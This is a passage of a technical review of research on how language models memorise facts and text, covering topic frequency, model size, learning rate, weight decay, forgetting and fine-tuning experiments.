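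Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder to understand. When Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered a set of real search queries, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the corpus. These people had a text containing the answer in front of them, so their scores do not show whether rare facts are harder to learn.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence of cause. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject of one of these questions and its answer (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and about equally badly on those that had lost few. Models therefore do seem to rely on these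 documents to answer common questions. The experiment can't show how much accuracy would improve if the count rose from 100 documents to 1,000, because deletion always reduces it to about zero.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Extending BLOOM's trend gave more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, although their paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of about 300 and the estimate extends their trend by a factor of millions.

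Accuracy also depends on which name a question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia 12B on questions that named the same things in different ways. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the thing itself and, less strongly, with the frequency of the name used.

### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combine model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models, counting some variants of the same model separately, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow, for example from "Education" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references.

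A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference in scholarly databases and compared its title, identifier, authors, year and venue with the records. A matching field raises the score, a conflicting one lowers it, and a missing one has no effect. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.6. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic, and the reference's quality is the product of the two scores. One of the five researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four compared its results with human judgements. Among 288 references, they found none that the program had certified as real but people judged to be invented.

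The formula is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P is the number of parameters, in billions. S is the number of works that a search for the topic finds in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The models come from four families and have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The best fit has α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%.

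The formula puts a 70-billion-parameter model almost exactly at the midpoint on environmental science, a topic with 247,835 works:

$$1.48 \times 1.845 + 0.46 \times 5.394 - 5.19 = 0.02, \qquad \sigma(0.02) = 0.51$$

Smith and colleagues also report straight-line fits, with slopes of 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters and 0.080 for each tenfold increase in works. The first slope comes from the Llama models alone and the second from all four families, so using them together mixes two fits. Both are lower than the sigmoid's slopes at its steepest point, which are a quarter of its coefficients, or 0.37 for parameters and 0.115 for works. The table shows what each version predicts from the same starting point.

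| Change | Sigmoid | Straight-line slopes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Ten times the works on the topic | 0.62 | 0.59 |

By the sigmoid, a topic's literature would have to grow about 1,600-fold to raise quality as much as a tenfold larger model does.

### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with an account of how models store facts. In this account, a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Two directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a space has room for only as many such directions as it has dimensions. A model has far more facts than that to store, so it uses directions that overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Looking up fact i then yields

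$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

where v<sub>i</sub> is the direction for fact i and the angle brackets measure overlap. The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from all the other facts.

Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Smith and colleagues treat this overlap as a floor that a fact's signal must exceed. They assume that the signal grows with the fact's frequency in the training data and that N grows with the number of parameters. A rare fact with a signal of 0.05 would fall below the floor in 100 dimensions but exceed it in 10,000. This floor is approximate because total interference also depends on the number of competing facts.

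To extend the account from single facts to a topic, Smith and colleagues assume that a few facts are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k<sup>−1.23</sup>, an exponent they measured on the concepts listed in OpenAlex. In this account, a model recalls every fact down to some rank and none below it. That rank is proportional to a power of P times a power of S, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. The sigmoid keeps quality between 0 and 1, and they chose it for convenience. They present the account as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation.

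If the account is right, larger models should recall less famous papers, and they do. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those named by the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models fill in templates. For example, eight of the nine political science references from a one-billion-parameter Llama were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

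### Testing the fit

The good fit is only weak evidence for this account. A straight line in the same two quantities explains 57% of the variance, so the sigmoid shape adds 3 percentage points. Other accounts in which size and frequency both help, with diminishing returns, would probably fit about as well. Size also leaves a lot unexplained, since two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had average scores of 0.61 and 0.45.

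The main problem is that S counts papers on a topic, while the account depends on the number of exposures to each fact. A larger literature repeats its best-known papers more often, but it also contains more papers to learn. Suppose each paper's frequency rises in proportion to S, the most that Smith and colleagues allow. By their exponent, a model can then recall 6.5 times as many papers from a literature ten times as large, so the share it can recall falls by about a third.

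Quality can still rise with S because the models choose which references to give. If a model can recall one paper in a thousand, it can easily list ten on a topic with a million papers, where it can recall about 1,000, but it can recall only one on a topic with 1,000 papers. The larger topic gets a much better score, although the typical paper in it is no better memorised. The coefficient β therefore can't be read as the effect of more exposures to a fact.

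The study also covers only 24 topics, and the broad ones differ from the narrow ones in more than frequency. A search of OpenAlex for "Energy" returns 8.6 million works, but the word appears in abstracts on many subjects. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are too narrow, because they treat all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent. A reference is an unusual kind of fact because its title has the same wording wherever it appears, so recalling it takes some verbatim as well as factual memorisation.

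The formula is least reliable when extrapolated far from the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. They also point out that the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on this topic. Across all 24 topics, however, that model's scores had almost no correlation with S.

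### Whether size helps with rare facts

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built a corpus that allows better counts. They split English Wikipedia into 10.5 million passages and labelled the people, places and other entities each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then trained models with 170 million, 600 million and one billion parameters on the passages. All the models had the same peak learning rate and batch size, whereas in most comparisons of model size these settings differ between models.

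The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages but hardly any better on facts with fewer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern with bigger models. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in its test, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 16%, and a far larger version of GPT-3 scored 19%.

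*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in OLMo 2. It used four-option multiple-choice questions to compare the most frequent entities in the model's corpus with entities whose names appear there exactly once.

| Model size | Frequent entities | Entities seen once | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 points |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 points |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 points |

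Here the larger models' accuracy improved more on rare entities than on frequent ones, which had little room to improve. Between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about 1.85 for both groups, from 6.4:1 to 11.8:1 for frequent entities and from 1.16:1 to 2.15:1 for rare ones, so by this measure size helped both equally.

An S-shaped relationship between model size and accuracy could reconcile these results. If a small model gets almost every question about rare facts wrong, a somewhat larger one gains little on them and more on common facts. Once a model is good at common facts, most of the remaining gains are on rare ones. This would explain why size seems to help with common facts in LMEnt's small models and with rare facts in OLMo 2.

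Better guessing may also explain part of the gain on rare entities. On questions about events after OLMo 2's release, accuracy rose from about 33% to 44% over the same range of sizes. Ye and colleagues had kept only questions that all three models failed when they had to produce the answer themselves. Some of the "once" entities were probably seen more than once, because exact-match counts are minimums, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains. Its own counts for OLMo 2 also leave out the last stage of pretraining, which used separate texts.

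A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for leading models has moved from storing rare facts to retrieving them.

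The encoding test is close to a test of verbatim memorisation, since the model continues a passage it was probably trained on. Rare facts may therefore resemble Model A's ferry notice, which the model could recite but not use to answer a question. But the contrast between the 5-point and 21-point gaps is less clear than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode rare facts eleven times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), and passing the encoding test is easier than answering all four questions. Gottesman and colleagues also found that page views are a poorer guide than counts of a fact in the corpus.

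### When models learn facts

Gottesman and colleagues also tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. Among the facts that appeared in training between two consecutive tests, they counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong on the first test and right on the second, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, but also more likely to forget them. In total, it learned 8% of facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

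The share of facts learned was higher in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest, than in any other interval. This doesn't mean that the model learned most of its facts then. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning did not follow the learning rate schedule.

These results don't show that a low learning rate causes learning, because the rate fell as training went on, so the last interval also came after the most training. By then the model had already seen many of the same facts and had become better at language in general. An answer counts as learned only when it becomes the model's first choice. If its probability rises from 1% to 10% to 25% over three intervals while the best wrong answer stays at 20%, the whole gain is recorded in the third interval, although earlier exposures produced much of the increase. A falling rate may also make existing knowledge more stable,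 because each training step on other text disturbs it less. That would improve answers even if the model learned no more from each new exposure.

The pattern also varied between facts. The model learned most about people's religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and most about countries between 80,000 and 100,000. It is also unclear how low the learning rate was. According to an appendix, the model was trained for six epochs, or about 650,000 steps. If the intervals come from the start of that run, the rate at step 100,000 would still have been about 94% of its peak, whereas in a one-epoch run it would have been close to its minimum. Separating the effect of the learning rate from that of the stage of training requires at least two runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same text at different rates.

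## Training at different learning rates

Claims that the learning rate affects memorisation usually rest on experiments by Tirumala and colleagues in 2022. They trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and tracked M(f), the share of tokens predicted correctly, during training. They used two corpora, WikiText-103 (about 103 million tokens) and the text used to train an earlier model, RoBERTa (about 39 billion tokens).

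### Passes needed to memorise a small corpus

WikiText-103 is small enough for a model to go through it many times, so T(N, τ) is measured in passes through the dataset. To reach M(f) = 0.9, each larger model needed fewer passes than the one below it. Models of every size reached 0.4 within the first few passes, and the gap between sizes widened as the threshold rose towards 0.95. When the task was to restore hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, smaller models reached thresholds up to about 0.6 sooner, but larger models were faster to reach thresholds above that.

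On the much larger RoBERTa corpus, larger models also needed fewer gradient steps to predict a given share of the current batch correctly. But every batch is new to the model during a first pass through the corpus, so the number of steps mostly reflects how fast the model learns to predict text in general.

The models in these comparisons were trained at different learning rates. To find out whether that explained the results, Tirumala and colleagues trained models of some of these sizes on WikiText-103 at a range of rates and counted the passes through the data needed to reach M(f) = 0.9. As the rate increased, the number of passes fell and then rose, changing little near its minimum. At any one rate, larger models needed fewer passes, and the number they needed generally varied less with the rate.

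Memorisation therefore speeds up with the learning rate only up to a point and then slows down again, so the common summary that a higher rate means more memorisation is incomplete. At very low rates, a model needs many passes over a text to memorise it because each pass changes the model so little. The paper does not explain the slowdown at high rates, but it may happen because large steps overshoot and steps on other text undo part of what each step added.

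Every run counted in the sweep ends at the same M(f), so the sweep measures how fast a model memorises, not how much. It also measures single-token accuracy, which is a poor guide to memorisation of whole passages. In a separate experiment, Tirumala and colleagues measured unbroken strings of correct tokens and found that they stayed far shorter than the average training sequence of 430 tokens, even when M(f) was high. The sweep also can't show how learning rate affects the amount of a passage a model would retain after a single pass through trillions of tokens.

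### Overfitting and the forgetting baseline

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Tirumala and colleagues defined the start of overfitting as the first pass after which the model did worse on held-out text. M(f) on the training text at that point was generally higher in larger models, so overfitting alone can't explain why they memorise more. However, part of the difference may be that larger models guess better.

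"Memorization Without Overfitting" measured forgetting by training a checkpoint once on the held-out part of WikiText-103 and then resuming normal training. M(f), the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, dropped quickly on the inserted text, then more and more slowly, and levelled off at what the paper calls the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models. Inserting the text at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass changed it by only about 0.001. Inserting the text several times before resuming raised the baseline by around 0.01, and spacing out the repetitions changed it by only about 0.001.

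A model predicts many tokens correctly even in text it has never trained on, so the baseline measures more than what the model retained from the insertion. Larger models predict more of these tokens, so the baseline would rise with size even if every model forgot the insertion completely. Forgetting also continued after M(f) had levelled off. The loss on the inserted text kept rising, so the model was giving the correct tokens lower and lower probabilities, although it still ranked many of them first.

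### Weight decay

Tirumala and colleagues trained without weight decay, which most developers use. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and in the AdamW optimiser the learning rate controls the amount of shrinking as well as the size of the new update. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, work out what this means for old training text. One AdamW step is

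$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\hat g_t$$

Here η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate at step t, λ is the weight decay setting and ĝ<sub>t</sub> is the averaged and rescaled gradient. Applying this rule from the start of training to step T gives

$$\theta_T = w_0\,\theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\eta_t\,\hat g_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda) \approx e^{-\lambda\sum_{i>t}\eta_i}$$

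The final parameters are thus a weighted sum of the starting values and all the updates, and w<sub>t</sub> is the fraction of update t that remains. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what is there. Half of an update remains after about 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the fraction is

$$(1 - 0.0003 \times 0.1)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

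so about 5% remains.

A higher learning rate makes an update larger but makes it fade sooner. The table shows the formula's results for an update at three constant rates, again with a weight decay of 0.1. All values are relative to a fresh update at a rate of 0.0001.

| Steps since the update | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.0003 | Rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 2.22 | 3.29 |
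| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

By this arithmetic, a high rate favours recent text and a low rate favours older text. The schedule matters too, because w<sub>t</sub> depends on the sum of all the learning rates after step t. If the rate has dropped to 0.00003, 74% of an update remains after another 100,000 steps. Text late in a run therefore produces small updates, but they fade little before training ends.

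### How well the formula predicts forgetting

The formula includes only the direct contribution of an update. An update also influences every later step, and training on other text can overwrite it even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore ran experiments to compare the formula with actual forgetting. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into web text, with 4 to 144 copies of each question, and trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the result. They kept another 10,000 questions out of training. The difference in accuracy between the inserted and excluded questions measures the effect of the inserted copies.

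Larger models and more copies both increased that difference. After training on 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question added 5 percentage points in the 124-million-parameter model and 20 in the 1.6-billion-parameter one. In a 350-million-parameter model, four copies added 11 points and 144 copies added 51. Training on more data reduced the difference. In the smallest model, twelve copies added 18 points after training on about 5 billion tokens, but had no measurable effect after about 37 billion.

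To see whether forgetting was the reason, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies in one early stretch of a run, then continued training on new text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the smallest model did no better on questions it had trained on 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. WikiText-103 is about that size, so the forgetting baseline may partly result from training repeatedly on one small corpus.

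They then continued training from the checkpoint saved after the insertions with four weight decay settings, changing nothing else. Stronger decay caused faster forgetting. They tracked forgetting for 62,500 steps at a setting of 0.1, but needed only 120 steps at the strongest setting. In all four runs, the model forgot faster than the formula predicts. A model without weight decay also forgot a great deal, although the formula predicts no forgetting in that case. The formula is therefore more useful as an upper limit on how much remains than as a prediction of how much a model will forget.

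An experiment on a larger model is consistent with this. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, four times each, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps, 13% of that gain remained. At the learning rate and weight decay of the worked example, 47% of an update would remain after that many steps, but the two percentages are only roughly comparable because accuracy is not proportional to the size of an update. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to forget to the same degree, which matches the ratio of their sizes.

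Overwriting by other text probably accounts for much of the extra forgetting, and weight decay may add to it indirectly. Weight decay shrinks the parameters, so a step of a given length changes the model more. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs with very different learning rates and parameter sizes but the same ratio between the two. Their loss curves nearly coincided, differing less than those of two runs that were identical except for their random starting values. Adjusting the learning rate of a run without weight decay to give the same ratio also made its loss closely follow that of a run with weight decay. Liu and colleagues did not measure memorisation, but if it behaves the same way as loss, weight decay erases old text partly by making each step on new text change the model more.

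Bordt and colleagues also applied the formula to the published settings of large training runs. By the end of OLMo-7B's training, the updates from the first 40% of the run had shrunk to almost nothing. The same was true of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the text from those stages. That conclusion can only hold for text that did not appear again later, and the evidence for it comes from benchmark questions. They warn that random strings and personal details may be forgotten at a different rate.

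Repeated copies help a model retain a text by renewing its memory of it. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay and training on other text both worked against recited sequences more strongly than against others. Spacing the copies out also seems to help. Bordt and colleagues' models retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training rather than bunched near the end.

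### Other experiments in pretraining

Few pretraining experiments appear to vary the learning rate, its schedule or weight decay and measure memorisation directly. Most of the available experiments use small models or indirect measures, and none isolates the effect of the schedule.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter models trained with different amounts of weight decay. As the decay increased, the gap between the models' loss on training text and on new text shrank steadily. This fits the finding that decay speeds up forgetting, but the gap is an average over a lot of text, so it can't show whether any particular passage could be extracted.

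*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) covers a wider range of rates, from 0.00001 to 0.003, in a small model that had to learn an artificial rule from examples. At 0.0001 and 0.0003, the model learned the rule quickly and then memorised the examples. Weight decay of 0.3 or more delayed memorisation considerably. Moderate rates did best, as in the curve from WikiText-103, but here higher rates prevented the model from learning the rule at all. An artificial rule is also a poor substitute for ordinary prose.

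Batch size also affects memorisation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that one-billion-parameter models reproduced more of their training text when trained with larger batches, and so with fewer steps for the same amount of computing. The increase was greatest for sequences that appeared more than 32 times during training. This may be partly because weight decay has fewer steps in which to act.

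### Learning rates in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specialised collection of text. It takes far less computation than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it at many learning rates. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison. It fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters on three collections: student essays containing names and phone numbers, invented job applications, and medical cases with invented patient codes added.

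The test for the medical cases was whether a model could link a patient's code to the right diagnosis without the description of the case. Each code occurs in only one training example. The test is closer to measuring factual than verbatim memorisation, because the prompt leaves out most of the training text. The memorisation score measures how reliably a model's probabilities separate details it trained on from comparable details it did not, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

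Each run ended when its loss on held-out text was lowest. Memorisation rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 combinations of text collection, model size and amount of data, at rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005. On the medical cases, the average score rose from about 0.3 at the lowest rate to about 0.8 at the highest.

A higher rate also moves a model further in each pass, so the model might memorise more only because it has had more training by the time it stops. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked for this. On the essays, the smallest model trained for nine or ten passes at the lowest rate and three to five at higher ones, yet it memorised least at the lowest rate. The researchers also compared medical-case runs at the same training loss. The runs with higher rates had memorised more at every loss compared, and a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest of three rates remained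 even when the loss was almost zero.

The effect is much smaller by another of their measures. They fine-tuned a second model at the same rate on the other half of the data, and subtracted the log probability it gave to each detail from the first model's. The average score on the medical cases stayed near 0.65 at every rate, and on the essays it rose only from about 0.45 to 0.6. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain that a high rate makes a model more confident about everything, and that the subtraction removes the part of this confidence that the two models share. A claim about the learning rate therefore depends on whether it concerns the whole probability a model gives to a private detail or only the part that comes from training on that person's record.

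Batch size again changes the effect of a given learning rate. In the normal procedure, each training step used 16 medical cases. When each step used only one case at the same learning rate, one pass through the data produced as much memorisation as seventy passes in batches of 16. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a large step stores more of an example's details before steps on other examples erase them, but they did not test this.

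*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares five learning rates. Here too, a model memorised its training data faster at 0.0002 than at 0.00005, and lower rates led to the same outcome after longer training. So a low rate can delay memorisation without preventing it, although in the medical-case runs of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, a gap in memorisation between high and low rates remained after long training.

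### Separating model size from the learning rate

Developers often give larger models lower learning rates, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and learning rate. In Tirumala and colleagues' main experiments, the peak rate fell from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.0001 for the largest, while the batch size grew from half a million to 2 million tokens. They took most of these settings from OPT, so the comparison of OPT models described earlier has the same problem. Pythia's larger models also trained at lower rates than its smaller ones. Olmo 3 is an exception, since its larger model had the higher rate.

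The lower learning rates used for larger models probably do not explain why they memorised WikiText-103 faster. The 13-billion-parameter model took about 50 steps per pass through the data, compared with about 200 for the 125-million-parameter model, and each step used a lower learning rate, yet the larger model still memorised faster. In the sweep, larger models also memorised faster at equal learning rates.

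In a long run with weight decay, training the larger model at a lower learning rate could bias a comparison of model sizes in either direction. With a weight decay of 0.1, an update keeps 37% of its size after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only 0.25% at 0.0006. A larger model trained at the lower rate would therefore retain more from early text even if size itself had no effect, but it would be at a disadvantage on recent text. In Pythia, a sequence's position in the training order did not affect its chance of being memorised, which suggests that this kind of fading did not dominate there.

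The choice of learning rates can reverse the apparent effect of model size. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned three Pythia models on the essays. When all three shared a learning rate, the one-billion-parameter model memorised the most, at each of three rates. When they trained it at 0.00001 and the two smaller models at 0.0001, it memorised less than the 70-million-parameter model.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, avoided this difference in rates. They fine-tuned five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, all at a peak rate of 0.00005 and for a single pass over a million sequences. They then counted the sequences that were extractable with 50 tokens of context, leaving out those that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. The memorised share m followed a power law in the number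 of parameters N:

$$m \propto N^{b}$$

| Fine-tuning data | b | 95% confidence interval | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times as much memorised |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Web text | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times |

The power law fitted better than the logarithmic rise that Carlini and colleagues found for GPT-Neo. The exponents for code and conversations are very uncertain because they were fitted to only five model sizes. The steep rise for web text starts from a low level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model memorised about 0.04% of the web text, compared with 3.7% of the code.

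Using one learning rate for every model does not fully isolate the effect of size. If large models work best at lower rates, 0.00005 may be low for the smallest Qwen model and high for the largest. The reversal on the essays suggests that memorisation would rise less steeply with size if each model were trained at the rate a developer would normally choose for it. Borkar and colleagues did not report a comparison of learning rates in their main experiments.

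Their data also show how much repetition matters within a single pass. They compared memorised and unmemorised sequences that were about equally easy for the model to learn, and counted how often short strings from each sequence occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For one group of mathematical texts, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for unmemorised ones. These counts fit Prashanth and colleagues' suspicion that Pythia's training data contained hidden repetition.

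Borkar and colleagues could also predict much of the memorisation before fine-tuning began. To get one useful signal, they trained the model for a single step on one sequence, measured how far the loss on that sequence fell, and then undid the step. In four of the six collections they tested, the most common kind of memorised sequence was one whose loss fell unusually fast for its starting level. They used this and other signals to rank the code sequences by risk of memorisation. Removing the riskiest 10% before fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced the memorised share from 3.72% to 1.87%, whereas removing a random 10% reduced it only to 3.65%.

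## Inserting texts into training a known number of times

In an ordinary corpus, some kinds of text are repeated more often than others. Suppose a model can recite 20% of software licences after one copy and 60% after 16, but no private letters after one copy and 10% after 16. The extra copies add 40 percentage points for licences and 10 for letters, or 25 on average. Now suppose 90% of the texts with 16 copies are licences and 90% of those with one copy are letters. The model then recites 55% of the texts with 16 copies and 2% of those with one. This gap of 53 points is more than double the average effect of the extra copies.

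Researchers can remove this distortion by letting chance decide how many copies of each text go into training. If Y<sub>i</sub>(k) is the score that text i would get after k copies, and K<sub>i</sub> is the number of copies it really gets, random assignment ensures that, on average,

$$E[\,Y_i(k) \mid K_i = k\,] = E[\,Y_i(k)\,]$$

Researchers can measure the left side, which is the average score of the texts that got k copies. They want to know the right side, which is the average score that all the texts would have had with k copies. In the example, with equal numbers of licences and letters, the model would recite 35% of the texts with 16 copies and 10% of those with one, so the measured gap would be the correct 25 points. Texts that get no copies show how much the model can guess without having seen them.

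### Resuming Pythia's training with new text

Another way to remove the distortion is to compare two training runs, one with a given text and one without it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) did this by resuming the training of Pythia models from saved checkpoints. This is the experiment the Stanford AI Lab post describes. The new texts were 100 sequences of 256 tokens from pages published after the end of 2020, when the Pile's coverage stops. They included Wikipedia articles, BBC news and code in programming languages released since then. None shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile.

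Huang and colleagues measured the longest passage of a text that the model could reproduce verbatim. They prompted it with every run of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens in the text, generated a continuation by greedy decoding, and recorded the longest match with the original that started at the continuation's first token.

### Text that seems to be memorised after one exposure

Before inserting anything, they looked at what the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia had already memorised. In a sample of 2,500 memorised sequences, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. The other 6% looked like evidence that a model can memorise a text after very few exposures, perhaps only one. Huang and colleagues read these sequences and sorted them into four kinds:

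- **Templates** (54%) have a fixed form, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary. Given the start of a Java function that gets a "membership manager", for example, the model writes the matching function that sets it.
- **Variations** (21%) differ from a common text in spacing, punctuation or a few words. One example is a psalm with an unusual format for its verse numbers.
- **Inductive patterns** (17%) are repeating or ordered sequences, such as a list of font files in rising sizes.
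- **Compositions** (8%) combine common elements by a rule that the prompt makes clear, such as drug names followed by their abbreviations.

Variations are a form of the hidden repetition that Prashanth and colleagues suspected behind recollected text. The model may not have needed to memorise the other kinds of sequence at all. For example, an earlier Pythia checkpoint could already complete the list of medical abbreviations. Most apparent cases of single-exposure memorisation in released models are therefore probably not real.

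To test single exposures directly, Huang and colleagues then resumed training from the checkpoint at step 80,000, put one new text into the first batch, and tested the model every ten steps for 200 steps. The model reproduced the longest verbatim stretches between 25 and 100 steps after the exposure, probably because of momentum. Even then, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens on average, and about 5 for texts with their tokens in random order. Larger batches led to shorter stretches.

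The conditions of this test favoured memorisation. The new text made up one part in 128 of its batch, whereas in Pythia's original training it would have made up about one part in 9,400. The learning rate was about twice what Pythia used at that stage. The optimiser also started afresh, which gives the first few batches an unusually large effect. Some of the 12 tokens were probably also easy to guess. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage after one exposure in normal pretraining. This may not hold for much larger models.

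### Later checkpoints and shuffled text

To find out whether better models memorise more, Huang and colleagues inserted texts into the training of models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of pretraining. For each size, every checkpoint continued training on the same data at the same constant learning rate, so only the starting point differed. Later checkpoints recited longer stretches of the inserted texts. This design separates the effect of training stage from that of the learning rate, which observations of a single run can't do. Eichin and colleagues found that much memorisation happens early in Pythia's training, but a model's ability to memorise new text evidently keeps growing after that.

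Huang and colleagues mention, when describing their set-up, that higher learning rates led to more memorisation at every checkpoint. This agrees with the rising part of Tirumala and colleagues' curve, but a passing remark is little evidence of how large the effect is or whether it reverses at even higher rates.

The larger model reproduced longer passages after 20 exposures than the smaller one did after 40. Model size may not be the only reason. To fit training on one graphics processor, the researchers used batches of 40 sequences for the larger model and 128 for the smaller one, so each inserted text had about three times the weight in the larger model's batches. But the larger model's learning rate was only about a quarter of the smaller one's, which probably reduced how much it memorised.

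Shuffled texts were harder to memorise than the originals at every checkpoint but one. This is evidence against the idea, which some researchers had suggested, that rare combinations of tokens make a passage easy to store. A better explanation is that models store part of a passage and fill in the rest from their general knowledge of language. A copy of the 160-million-parameter model trained without the inserted texts could still predict about a quarter of the tokens that the copy trained on them reproduced.

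Experiments on the models' internal states support this explanation. Huang and colleagues replaced a model's internal state at one token of a prompt with its state while processing unrelated text, then checked whether the next recited token changed. In the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much", "thank" depended on the name "Dursley" in the prompt. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, "much" depended only on the words just before it. A better language model can predict more such words from the words just before them, so it has less to memorise.

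### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, whereas resumed training covers only a short part of a run. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each combination was trained with and without inserted texts, which included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though some smaller sets used only powers of 16. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts.

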